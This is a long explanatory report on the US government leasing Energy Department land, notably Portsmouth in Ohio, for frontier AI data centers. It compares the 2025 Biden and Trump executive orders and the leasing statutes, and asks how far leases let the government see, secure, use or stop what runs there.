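# AI data centers on US federal land: the Energy Department's site programs and the control they give the government

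## What does the government own when an AI data center stands on its land?

Since January 2025 the United States government has offered federal land to companies that build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the sites belong to the Department of Energy (DOE), which inherited them from the program that built the country's nuclear weapons. The largest project is at Portsmouth in southern Ohio, where the government used to enrich uranium. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would rent about 8 gigawatts of computing there for twenty years. Another company, SB Energy, will build, own and operate the data center on a mix of private and DOE land. The government will be a landlord to one of the largest AI data centers in the world, but it is unclear how far that will let it see, secure, use or stop what happens inside.

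### Frontier training clusters

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting, step by step, the numbers that determine its output, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training on a single chip would take too long, so developers split each step across many thousands of chips. Fast links let the chips work as one machine, exchanging results before the next step begins. A frontier training cluster is a group of AI chips linked this way and large enough to train a model at or near the state of the art.

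A data center's need for power grows with its number of chips. An advanced AI chip, with its share of memory and networking, draws roughly one to three kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle, and runs day and night for the weeks or months of a training run. At two kilowatts each, half a million chips need a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and removing the heat takes additional electricity. Developers therefore often count in IT gigawatts, which include only the power drawn by the computing equipment. OpenAI's 8 gigawatts are IT gigawatts. DOE had announced a 10-gigawatt data center at the site in March 2026, and cooling and other overhead may explain part of the difference.

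*Executive Order 14141* (Biden, 2025), which told the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for land to lease, defined a "frontier AI data center" as one in which a company could develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art, judged by either its performance or the computing used to develop it. President Trump revoked the order six months later, but the definition is still useful. It sets no threshold in chips or megawatts, so the standard rises as the industry's biggest clusters grow, and a building that qualifies in 2028 could fall below it by 2032 with the same chips. The definition also depends on what the building could do, so a tenant that only answered customers' questions with finished models would still occupy a frontier AI data center. The order used a separate term, "frontier AI training," for the act of developing a model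 that meets the standard.

The distinction matters at Portsmouth because OpenAI says it is contracting for the site to meet both its long-term needs for frontier training and growing demand for its products. The Permitting Council (2026), a federal body that coordinates permits for large projects, emphasized training, calling the campus a "frontier training AI data center".

### Why the Energy Department has the land

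DOE's land holdings date back to the Manhattan Project, the Second World War program to build the atomic bomb. The project built laboratories and factories at places such as Los Alamos in New Mexico, Hanford in Washington State and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In 1946 Congress gave them to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress abolished the commission in the mid-1970s, and in 1977 the new DOE took over its weapons work, along with federal programs for oil, gas and electricity, according to the Department of Energy's *Corporate Overview* (2021).

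A uranium enrichment plant needs much the same kind of site as an AI campus. When the Atomic Energy Commission began looking for a third plant site in 1951, its surveyors sought cheap and plentiful electricity, water, labor, transport and a large stretch of mostly flat ground, according to the Department of Energy's *The Role of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Cold War History* (2017). Executive Order 14141 called for suitable terrain, nearby high-voltage lines and fast telecommunications. Portsmouth was at first a weak third choice in the Ohio Valley, but the commission chose it after business and civic groups in Louisville protested and labor disputes near Cincinnati raised concerns. On August 12, 1952, the day the commission announced its decision, the government filed to condemn every affected tract so that nobody could bid up the price. It kept about 4,000 acres.

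The plant needed an extraordinary amount of electricity for its time. Portsmouth Virtual Museum's *Uranium Enrichment* describes an agreement for the continuous delivery of 1,950 megawatts, supplied by two new coal-fired power stations. OpenAI's computing equipment alone would draw about four times as much. The first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, will rely largely on the existing lines of the utility AEP, but everything after that needs new power plants and new transmission.

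Different DOE offices now manage different parts of the department's land. DOE created its Office of Environmental Management in 1989 to clean up after weapons production and nuclear research. The work covered 107 sites, according to the department's *About the Office of Environmental Management*, and 15 remain, including Portsmouth. In August, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the cleanup office's estimate that the remaining work could last until 2100 and cost between $641 billion and $840 billion (GAO 2026). That cost helps explain why DOE welcomes tenants. SB Energy has promised to pay for faster cleanup at Portsmouth as part of its agreement.

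The weapons complex belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has been a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy (DOE) since 2000. Its sites include Savannah River in South Carolina. DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of the seventeen national laboratories. When DOE asked industry in 2025 about building AI infrastructure on its land, it listed sixteen sites across these branches, including Argonne National Laboratory and the Pantex weapons plant. A developer may therefore deal with a cleanup office at one site and the NNSA at another.

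Contractors run most of these sites day to day. Under a management and operating contract, the government owns the laboratory or plant, sets its objectives and keeps control of security, safety and spending, while a private organization supplies the managers and staff. DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces the model to the Manhattan Project and names Stanford University, for example, as the contractor for the SLAC accelerator laboratory. In 2020, DOE had about 13,000 federal employees and more than 95,000 laboratory and contractor staff.

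The government has also used a looser arrangement at Portsmouth. In 1993 it transferred enrichment operations there to USEC, a corporation that Congress had created to run the business commercially and that was later privatized. USEC stopped production in 2001 and, as the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Background* notes, returned the plant to DOE in 2011 for demolition. An AI company on the same land brings its own facility, whereas USEC sold uranium enriched in a plant that the government had built.

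### Leases and layers

The company, called the lessee, signs a ground lease with the government. This is a long lease of the land alone, and the lessee builds and owns what stands on it. Depending on the contract, the buildings may pass to the government when the lease ends, or the lessee may have to remove them. An easement is a narrower right to use someone else's land for one purpose, such as running a power line or a pipeline across it, without taking possession. A large campus may need a ground lease for its buildings and easements for the lines that supply them.

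The company that leases the land does not have to be an AI company. At Portsmouth, the Department of Energy (2026) is leasing land to an affiliate of SB Energy, a developer of power plants and data centers that belongs to the Japanese group SoftBank. OpenAI is the end user, meaning the AI developer that rents the finished data center and trains or runs models in it, and its twenty-year lease is with SB Energy. If DOE wants OpenAI to respect a condition, both contracts have to include it, unless DOE also signs an agreement with OpenAI directly. The leasing framework in Biden's order had also allowed one company to own the facilities and another to operate them.

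It helps to picture the whole as a stack of five layers, each of which can have a different owner. From the ground up, Portsmouth looks like this:

| Layer | What it consists of | Who owns it at Portsmouth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Land | The ground under the campus | The government in part, SB Energy in part |
| 2. Building | Data halls, cooling, internal wiring | SB Energy |
| 3. Power supply | Power plants, substations, transmission lines | Mostly private companies; one report has the government owning the gas plant |
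| 4. Chips | The linked AI processors, all from Nvidia | Private companies |
| 5. Models | The trained systems and their weights | OpenAI |

A government can own the land under a data center without owning any of the other layers, and at Portsmouth it owns only part of the land. The company's permitting notice, SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, placed the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the DOE site. The Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026), the public record of the federal permits, now covers two data center buildings on about 1,300 private acres. Those two are a fraction of the project, which could include up to seventeen buildings at and around the campus under the terms that Pike County (2026) published in November. Clauses in a DOE ground lease apply only to the leased acres unless the parties agreed otherwise, so the government's control over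 a building depends on its location almost as much as on the wording of the lease.

The government may also own the third layer, the power supply. Baxtel, a website that tracks the data center industry, reports that the US government will own the 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation planned for the campus, for which Japan is providing $33.3 billion under a trade agreement. DOE's announcements present SB Energy as the builder and don't identify an owner, so Baxtel's claim needs confirmation. If it is right, the government would own the power plants the computers depend on, which is a stronger position than owning the land.

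### Four powers and the roles that carry them

A government may want several kinds of control over a frontier cluster. It may want to see who is using the chips, how large a training run is, and what the resulting model can do. It may want to set security requirements, such as guards, background checks, and network rules that prevent theft of the model weights. It may want to use the computing power or the models for its own purposes. And it may want to be able to stop a single training run or shut down the whole site.

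A government can have some of these powers without the rest. The lease terms in Executive Order 14141 included cooperation on model testing with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), security standards that extended to model weights, and government access to models for national security work. These terms correspond to seeing, securing and using. None of the order's ten listed terms provided for halting a training run. The closest one required companies to limit the involvement of people or investors the government objected to on national security grounds.

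How useful each of these powers is depends on the role in which the government holds it. A landlord has the powers the lease grants. The lessee's promises bind the lessee, and the landlord's last resort is to end the lease, which is a drastic response to one disputed training run. A regulator's authority comes from statute, so it applies on private land without anyone's consent, but it covers only the subject of the statute. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers must approve work affecting waters on SB Energy's private land at Portsmouth, but that gives it no authority over what OpenAI trains there.

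A customer gets what it pays for and can threaten to buy elsewhere. That threat has little effect on a company whose other customers are waiting for the same chips. A lender can attach conditions to a loan and enforce them until the borrower has repaid it. An owner makes its own decisions, except those it has signed away. One government can hold several of these roles through different departments, which don't necessarily coordinate. At Portsmouth, DOE is the landlord, the Army is a regulator, and the Commerce Department awarded the funding for the gas plants.

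The US government has been both an owner and a regulator in nuclear energy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it owned the reactors and production plants for security reasons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the government their regulator, though it remained the owner of the weapons program.

Some people want the state to own frontier AI clusters outright, for reasons that resemble those of 1946. Supporters worry that a model could help its user build weapons or cripple a power grid, and that a thief would need only a copy of the weights, so they would rather not depend on a company's promises in a lease. If the government owned a cluster, it would not have to negotiate for access and could switch the machines off without first taking a tenant to court. There is also a democratic argument that decisions about such a powerful technology should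 rest with people whom voters can remove.

One objection to this is the cost, which Baxtel puts at up to $500 billion for Portsmouth alone. The government would also need people able to run the machines, and most of them work for the companies. The Atomic Energy Commission dealt with that problem by hiring contractors, who still do most of the daily work at NNSA's eight sites, according to GAO. But GAO has kept DOE's oversight of its contractors on its list of high-risk federal activities since 1990, even though the contractors work at the government's own sites.

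## What did the 2025 executive orders ask of companies in return for federal land?

Presidents Biden and Trump both chose to lease federal land to AI companies and leave the data centers in private hands, but they disagreed about what the companies should give in return. Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, and listed ten terms for agencies to write into the leases. On July 23, Trump revoked that order and issued Executive Order 14318, which lists no lease terms.

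An executive order instructs federal agencies, so neither order placed duties on companies directly. A developer would have taken on Biden's terms only by signing a lease that included them, and could have built on private land instead.

### Choosing the sites and the tenants

Biden gave the Secretaries of Defense and Energy until February 28, 2025, to identify at least three sites each, if possible, where a company could have a frontier AI data center running by the end of 2027. They were to favor sites with clean air, neighbors who wanted a data center, and distance from federally protected waters. The secretaries then had to open a competition by March 31, close it within thirty days and announce the winners by June 30. Agencies would aim to issue all the permits needed for construction by the end of the year.

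Applicants had to submit plans for financing, construction, security and the eventual removal of the buildings, along with a description of the frontier training they planned. The secretaries chose between applicants using sixteen criteria. Some were ordinary concerns for a landlord, such as money and building experience. Others concerned AI, including the quality of the planned training, the skill of the applicant's scientists and its plans for commercializing model weights. The secretaries also had to ask the Attorney General how their choices would affect competition in the industry, and to pick at least one group of small or medium-sized organizations if a qualified group applied.

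When companies compete for the same site, they have a reason to offer more than the minimum, so the government can get promises that it could not get with a fixed list of terms. This leverage depends on having several serious bidders, and it ends when the winner signs.

The winners could own the facilities they built. Officials told reporters that a company would also own the materials it created on the site (Parvini, 2025, *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly*). The government would have kept only one of the five layers, the land.

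Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) called the timetable ambitious for projects that often take years to permit. It also noted that the order did not make it easier to get the many non-federal permits that new transmission lines would probably need.

### The terms that concerned AI

Biden told the secretaries to require the ten terms only "to the extent consistent with" their legal powers, and only where a term did not conflict with national defense, national security or the public interest. The first condition applies to every executive order, since a president cannot give an agency a power that Congress has withheld. The second gave the secretaries some discretion. A secretary who thought a term would drive away every bidder could have argued that omitting it served the public interest, and the order gave outsiders no right to sue over the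 omission.

Five of the ten terms concerned the AI work itself. One would have given the government some view of the models by requiring whoever owned or operated the data center to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The agreement would have provided for joint research and evaluations to assess national security and other significant risks from any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site. Biden set no standard that a model had to meet, so the institute would have had no new power to block a model it found dangerous. The term also didn't require reports on individual training runs. The government would have had the description of planned training from the original application, which might have been years out of date by the time the data center was running.

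The order allowed for outside partners, but it defined the parties bound by the lease terms as the companies that had contracted with Defense or DOE. That wording also fits poorly with a project like Portsmouth, where SB Energy will own and operate the data center and OpenAI will own the models. If the order had applied there, SB Energy would have signed the agreement with the institute, but the institute would still have needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the models.

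A second term required companies to report who was funding the data center and the models running there, as far as the government needed this to judge security risks. Companies also had to limit the involvement of any person to whom the Secretary of Defense or Energy objected on national security grounds. These requirements served two of the four powers, seeing and securing. Read broadly, the restriction on involvement also came close to a power to stop the work, because it applied to anyone developing, operating or using models at the site, and in law a "person" can be a company. A secretary might have tried to use it against the AI developer. But Biden's stated concern was outside money and influence, and a developer would surely have fought such a reading in court.

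The main security term required companies to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The standards had to protect the site's buildings, equipment and data, as well as the model weights. The Commerce Department would choose them from existing standards, in consultation with Defense, DOE and the Director of National Intelligence, while the AI Safety Institute wrote new guidelines for frontier training. It was therefore impossible to know in January 2025 how demanding this term would be.

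Biden's order backed this up with a separate instruction, outside the ten terms, that required Defense to issue regulations within a year to protect computing hardware at its sites, with penalties for violations. The regulations had to include the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services for government use. The order also required DOE to impose essentially the same requirements on its land as far as the law allowed. Penalties would have given the government an option short of ending a lease. Trump revoked the order almost six months before the regulations were due.

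The fourth term gave the government a right to use the models. Companies had to take part in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security. Where appropriate, they also had to commit to giving the government access for national security work, on terms at least as good as market rates. A company could not then have refused the government as a customer, but the government would still have had to pay, and the term gave it no priority over other customers when computing power was short.

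The fifth required a plan to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms on nondiscriminatory terms. "Spare" meant whatever the company had not dedicated to frontier training or allocated under another provision. A developer that used its full capacity for training would have had little to share, and any sharing would have benefited other companies rather than provided computing power for the government's own use.

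### The terms about money, power and chips

The other five terms gave the government no say over AI. The lease had to set targets of starting construction by January 1, 2026, and reaching full operation by December 31, 2027. Companies had to pay every cost, including the agencies' environmental reviews, new transmission lines, the eventual removal of the facilities and the fair market value of the land.

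The most demanding of these terms required a company to secure enough new clean generation to match the data center's consumption hour by hour, from plants that could deliver power to the site. Hourly matching rules out the method many companies use, which is to match consumption over a whole year, so that solar power bought at noon can offset gas-fired power used at night. Biden's definition of clean energy included nuclear and geothermal power, and fossil-fuel plants that captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently. The gas plants planned for Portsmouth would have needed carbon capture on that scale to qualify. A weaker term required companies to explore additional clean sources, such as geothermal power, and uses for waste heat.

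AI developers that owned and operated data centers had to buy an "appropriate share" of their most advanced chips, by value, from US factories, or submit a plan to make US-made chips usable in their data centers as soon as practicable. Agencies would set the share for each project, according to Insurance Journal's *Biden Signs Executive Order to Ensure Power for AI Data Centers* (2025).

### Why Biden wanted conditions, and what critics said

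The White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) argued that powerful AI had to run on American soil so that adversaries could not access it and the country would not depend on others for it. Parvini reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House national security official, told reporters that leading developers would want training data centers of up to five gigawatts by about 2028. OpenAI's plans for Portsmouth exceed five gigawatts, though most of that capacity is due later.

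The government set the conditions so that the public would share in the benefits and not bear the costs. The White House presented the lease obligations as a way to hold developers accountable, and its summary listed high labor standards and prevailing wages among them. The order itself made labor standards one of the criteria for choosing a winner but did not include them in the ten terms.

Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* warned that the order's demanding requirements could favor large technology companies, which can afford to comply, or deter private investors altogether. A High Country News article, republished by Mother Jones as *This Late-Breaking Biden Executive Order Could Further Empower the AI Oligarchy*, made a related complaint. The worry about favoring large companies is reasonable, but the requirements were probably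 a minor part of the problem, because a gigawatt-scale data center costs tens of billions of dollars, which excludes small firms whatever the lease requires. Biden tried to compensate with provisions for small consortia and spare computing power.

In his 2025 executive order, Biden offered companies federal land at market value and help with permits, and asked for ten commitments in return. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress, would have given companies a better deal. The government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits, and AI companies would commit to investing in security and protecting important technology from adversaries.

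Environmental groups thought Biden had asked for too little. Just Security noted that the rush to finish permits by the end of 2025, with exemptions from detailed environmental study, could undermine the order's goals. Biden told DOE to draft reporting requirements that covered water use, though DOE only had to release the draft for public comment. J. Alan Roberson, who heads an association of state drinking water officials, was therefore not quite right when he told Parvini that the order could have made agencies collect data on water use but did not.

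### From Biden's order to Trump's

Biden's order stayed in force for the first six months of Trump's term, but the Department of Energy (DOE) did not follow it closely. On April 7, a week after Biden's deadline for opening the competition, DOE was still asking industry for ideas. DOE's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) cited Trump's own AI order of January 23 as its policy basis. It kept nearly the same dates as Biden's order, with construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. It also kept the idea that the company would bear all costs, but only as a term that a lease "could include".

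The request's section on lease terms did not mention model weights, model testing or investors. Two other terms remained only in weaker form, as questions to industry. DOE asked whether companies could share computing power with researchers from DOE or local universities, and which data center components they could buy from American manufacturers. The request mentioned physical security and cybersecurity as possible challenges for a project but proposed no requirements for either.

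When Trump issued the July order, the Department of Energy had not yet selected its first four sites, at Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, or invited developers to them, so Biden's terms had not bound any company on those sites. Signed leases would have been harder to undo, because a contract stays in force after the president revokes the order it was signed under.

### What Trump's order offered

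Trump replaced Biden's order with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025). The new order defines a "Data Center Project" by size, whereas Biden's defined a frontier AI data center by what it could do. To qualify, a facility must need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity for AI work, which may be training, answering users' requests, running simulations or generating synthetic data. At two kilowatts per chip, 100 megawatts is enough for about 50,000 chips, or roughly an eightieth of what OpenAI plans at Portsmouth.

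The order's benefits go to a "Qualifying Project", which has to pass only one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy has designated it.

Any data center that meets the basic definition already passes the test on electricity. The other tests mainly matter for the projects that supply data centers, such as power plants, transmission lines and chip factories, which can qualify in their own right. The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, along with any other source that can run on demand, but does not list wind or solar.

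Trump did not give Interior, DOE or the Defense Department a list of commitments to obtain from tenants. Interior and DOE must offer "appropriate authorizations" for sites they identify, after consulting industry. They must also consult the Commerce Department about which companies should receive the authorizations. The Defense Department must identify suitable sites on military bases and lease available land competitively to support its own energy, workforce and mission needs, subject to security considerations. Interior and DOE do not have to hold a competition.

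Biden wanted tenants to cover every cost, while Trump told Commerce to set up financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and commitments to buy a project's output. Combined with faster permits, this support resembles what IFP had proposed the government offer companies, but without the security commitments IFP wanted from them in return.

Most of the order deals with permits. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study environmental effects before major decisions, but a "categorical exclusion" spares routine types of action from detailed study. Trump gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help data centers, and told the White House's environmental council to work with them on new ones. Projects can also enter FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permits for large projects and publishes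 their timetables. The Environmental Protection Agency must develop or change regulations under the main pollution laws to help speed up permits, and must identify polluted sites that developers could reuse. Wildlife agencies are to cover ten years of common construction work in a single review rather than project by project. The Army has to consider whether data centers need their own nationwide permit for work that affects waters.

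Biden had used several of the same tools, including categorical exclusions, FAST-41 and nationwide permits, but had reserved most of them for federal sites and clean power. Trump extended them to large data centers generally. Federal land now gives developers less of an advantage, because they can get much of the same help with permits on private land.

Under the order, federal aid is exempt from NEPA review if the agency lacks substantial control over how a project uses it. The order presumes that the agency lacks such control when the aid is worth less than half of the project's cost. Attaching detailed operating conditions to a loan might weaken that presumption and trigger a review, so agencies have a reason to attach few conditions.

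### The reasons for dropping the conditions

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by saying that Biden's order would have burdened data centers with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". The climate criticism is fair. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) counted a dozen mentions of "clean power" in the order, and two of the ten lease terms were about it. DEI requirements are hard to find in the text, since none of the ten terms concerned DEI and the order used the word "diversity" only once, about the geology of geothermal sites.

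The White House gave no reason for dropping the terms on model weights, model testing, investors and government access, which ended when it revoked the whole order that contained them. The administration argued more broadly that complex federal rules delay large projects and that delay helps foreign competitors. If so, any condition that slows a developer down or sends it elsewhere also harms security. But this argument is much stronger against requiring hourly clean power, which takes new power plants, than against requiring a testing agreement, which takes a signature and some staff time.

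Critics of the July order focused on pollution. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, wrote that Trump's plan would let companies skirt the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. The president cannot waive either law, so the order's effect depends on the regulations the Environmental Protection Agency writes.

AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* goes much further. The institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, would prefer to keep data centers off public land. Failing that, it wants Congress to require that public research institutions own and operate the centers, and that the centers use renewable power at every hour and report monthly to a federal agency. It also wants Congress to forbid their use for defense and weapons research, the opposite of Biden's term on national security access. Unlike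 Biden's terms, conditions set by Congress would not lapse with a change of president. The institute's conditions would also end the current leasing program, since no AI developer would finance a campus it could not own or use for its own models.

### Federal land and security in the AI Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan, a long list of policy recommendations reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), on the same day as the July order. The plan adds little on land. It recommends that agencies with large landholdings identify sites suited to big data centers and the power plants that serve them.

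Several of its other recommendations address the same issues as Biden's terms but don't use leases. One is that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. Another is that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud companies that guarantee it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This access would be stronger than what Biden wanted, because it would cover the computers as well as the models and put the military ahead of other customers, but it would apply only in an emergency.

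The plan recommends keeping foreign adversaries' hardware and software out of AI infrastructure. It also calls for new technical standards for data centers that can resist the most capable foreign governments, but these are for military and intelligence use. They would not cover a commercial training cluster on DOE land unless it also did that kind of work. The plan proposes that agencies work with leading developers to protect the companies' own technology from hackers and insiders, whereas Biden would have made protecting model weights a condition of the lease.

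CAISI can test models from any developer willing to cooperate, wherever it trains them, while lease terms apply only to companies that choose federal land. But a developer can stop cooperating with CAISI without losing its site.

Trump addressed related matters in other orders, including Executive Order 14299 on advanced nuclear reactors, the order that created the Genesis Mission (DOE's platform for AI in science), and a June 2026 order on AI and cyber defense, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes. Revoking Biden's order removed DOE's instruction to negotiate for the ten terms, but DOE could still seek any that its legal powers allowed.

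In the table, "replaced" means that the July order or the Action Plan pursued a similar aim by other means, usually weaker ones.

| Biden's lease term | Power it served | Fate by the end of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target dates for construction and full operation | None | Dropped from the July order; DOE's April request had kept nearly the same dates |
| Company pays all costs | None | Kept in part: a possible lease term in DOE's April request, but the July order also offered federal financial support |
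| New clean power, matched by the hour | None | Dropped; the July order supports gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power |
| Exploring further clean energy and uses for waste heat | None | Dropped |
| Security standards covering model weights | Secure | Replaced by standards for military and intelligence data centers and by voluntary collaboration with developers |
| Agreement with the AI Safety Institute to evaluate models | See | Replaced by CAISI evaluations in partnership with developers, on any land |
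| Reporting and limits on investors and partners | See, secure | Dropped |
| Government access to models for national security | Use | Replaced by proposed agreements for priority computing power in an emergency |
| Spare computing power for small firms | None for the government itself | Replaced by a proposal to improve the market for renting computing power |
| Share of chips made in US factories | None | Replaced by a general preference for American products, with no set share |

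## Which laws let agencies lease land for data centers, and what limits them?

After Trump revoked Biden's lease terms, DOE could still ask tenants for model testing or security standards, as far as its legal powers allowed. Those powers come from Congress, which the Constitution puts in charge of federal property, so an agency needs a statute before it can lease land. Four statutes matter most for data centers.

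| Statute | Land and purpose | Length | Payment | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 161(g), Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | DOE property, leased as part of DOE's functions | No limit stated | No price stated | None stated |
| Hall Amendment (1993) | Acquired land that DOE does not currently need, at a site due to close or change | Ten years, plus a possible option to renew for longer | Cash or in kind, and may be below market rent | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or state agreement that the lease is environmentally safe |
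| General easement statute, 40 U.S.C. 1314 | Limited rights over federal land, such as a route for a power line | No limit stated | Optional | Agency finding that the easement will not harm the government's interests |
| Military leasing statute, 10 U.S.C. 2667 | Military land not needed for the time being but not surplus | Five years, unless the department approves longer | At least fair market value, in cash or in kind | Competition in most cases; reports to Congress on larger leases |

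### Leasing Energy Department land

DOE relies mainly on section 161(g) of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress wrote it for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose powers DOE inherited. The provision, as given in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2201*, authorizes the commission to lease property "as provided in this chapter". A strict reader could take that phrase to mean that DOE may lease land only where another part of the Act provides for it. DOE reads it more broadly. Its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which offered about 245 acres at Oak Ridge to data center and power companies, cites the Act as authority for leases to non-federal tenants.

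A lease under section 161(g) must also serve DOE's functions. That is easy to show for a data center that supports a national laboratory and harder for one that serves only commercial customers. The Oak Ridge request lists DOE's work in science, energy and national security among its goals, but it also aims to meet commercial demand. If a court found that DOE had exceeded its authority, the tenant would bear much of the risk, because the Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that officials cannot bind the government to a contract Congress has not authorized.

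The Hall Amendment gives DOE clearer authority over a narrower range of land. It applies at Paducah in Kentucky, a former uranium enrichment site that closed in 2013, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. The land must be "acquired", which normally means the government bought or condemned it. Portsmouth meets that test because the government condemned the land there in 1952. But Mondaq's *Trump Administration Makes Move to Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* notes that some DOE sites may be public land that the Interior Department withdrew for DOE's use, which the amendment probably wouldn't cover.

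Ten years is short for a data center lease, and OpenAI's agreement with SB Energy at Portsmouth runs for twenty. The Secretary of Energy can include an option to renew for more than ten years after finding that such a lease promotes national security or the public interest. An option that the tenant alone can exercise is almost as good for the tenant as a long lease. If DOE has to agree to the renewal, it can renegotiate in year ten, when it will know far more about what frontier models can do.

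The Hall Amendment also requires DOE to get outside agreement that a lease is safe for people and the environment. The EPA must agree at sites on its list of the most contaminated places, and a state official decides elsewhere. According to the text on FindLaw, DOE can go ahead if the EPA or the state official doesn't respond within 60 days. DOE can use the rent for cleanup at the same site if Congress appropriates the money.

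DOE has cited 40 U.S.C. 1304(b) as its authority to grant easements, and Perkins Coie repeats the citation, but that provision covers transferring land to state and local governments that are widening public roads. DOE almost certainly means section 1314, the general easement statute. Section 161(q) of the Atomic Energy Act also authorizes easements.

Under section 1314 of the U.S. Code, an agency granting an easement can reserve the right to end it if the holder breaks a condition, abandons the easement or leaves it unused for two years. Ending the easement for a campus's only power line would shut down the computers. At Oak Ridge, however, DOE plans to grant easements to the utilities rather than the data center company, so a condition about AI would bind the utilities, which don't control the models.

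### Leasing military land

The military leasing statute gives the government more protection as a landlord. Under the version in the U.S. Code, the military department must keep the right to revoke a lease at any time, unless it finds that waiving this right would serve national defense or the public interest. Few banks would finance a multibillion-dollar building on those terms, so a large AI campus would probably need that exception.

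The military can also accept rent in the form of services related to the activity on the land. A data center tenant could arguably pay in computing time, which would give the military direct use of the machines. But the lease cannot commit the Defense Department to payments of more than $500,000 a year. To buy a large amount of computing, the military would need a separate contract.

Congress watches military leases more closely than DOE's. The military must report to the Armed Services committees before leasing out land worth more than $750,000 a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Real Property Transactions*. Representative Garamendi's *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026) would go further by requiring a written certification at least 90 days before the Defense Department agrees to any commercial data center. It refers to harm to military readiness and to local energy and water supplies, but its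 published opening does not mention AI models.

### Conditions that have nothing to do with the land

A president's conditions bind a company only through a signed lease, and it is unclear whether an agency may put any condition it chooses into one. A landlord clearly has an interest in fire safety and contaminated soil, but testing whether a tenant's AI model could help someone build a biological weapon has little to do with the land.

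The wording of the statutes supports a broad power to set lease terms, at least for some sites. The Hall Amendment lets the Secretary of Energy set terms he considers "appropriate to promote national security or the public interest", and Congress gave the military similar discretion. A requirement to test for dangerous capabilities fits that language well. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to agencies, but it accepted that a word like "appropriate" can leave an agency room to choose.

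Courts have also let the government choose its business partners much as a private company would. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to let steel companies challenge the minimum wages that the government required of its suppliers. A federal appeals court in Washington went further in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), upholding President Carter's demand that large contractors follow his guidelines on wages and prices. A company that dislikes DOE's terms can build on private land, and a company that signs will have trouble arguing later that it did not agree to them.

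The case against also relies on the distinction between a business partner and a regulator. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down President Clinton's order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The court found that he was using the government's buying power to set labor policy, in conflict with federal labor law. Several appeals courts later blocked President Biden's rule that contractors' employees be vaccinated against Covid-19, finding that a statute about efficient purchasing did not let him manage public health. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but it vacated its decision after the rule ended.

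Opponents of a testing clause could similarly argue that DOE was regulating AI with a power Congress gave it to manage land. The argument would be strongest for a lease under section 161(g), where Congress said nothing about national security terms. It would also be fairly strong for an easement, because section 1314 allows only the conditions that an agency head considers necessary to protect the government's interests. DOE could answer that assessing nuclear and other security risks is already part of its work.

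The Constitution also limits what a lease can require. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make health charities adopt its views on prostitution in return for funding. Congress could decide what the money paid for, but it could not use the money to control speech outside the program. A lease term that dictated a chatbot's political opinions would face the same objection. A term that restricted what all of the company's models could say, wherever they were made, might face it too.

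Under *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a condition on a building permit must relate to the harm the building would cause. This protection is less useful to a tenant than to a landowner because it covers people who want to build on their own land, and a data center company has no right to build on DOE land.

A clause in a Hall Amendment or military lease that requires security tests for models trained at the site would probably survive a legal challenge, because it has a national security purpose and covers only what the tenant does on the property. The same clause in a section 161(g) lease would be more open to challenge, but DOE could reduce the risk by also relying on the Hall Amendment where a site qualifies. Under any of these laws, the lessee's contract with the end user would need the same clause.

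### What happens when the government changes its mind

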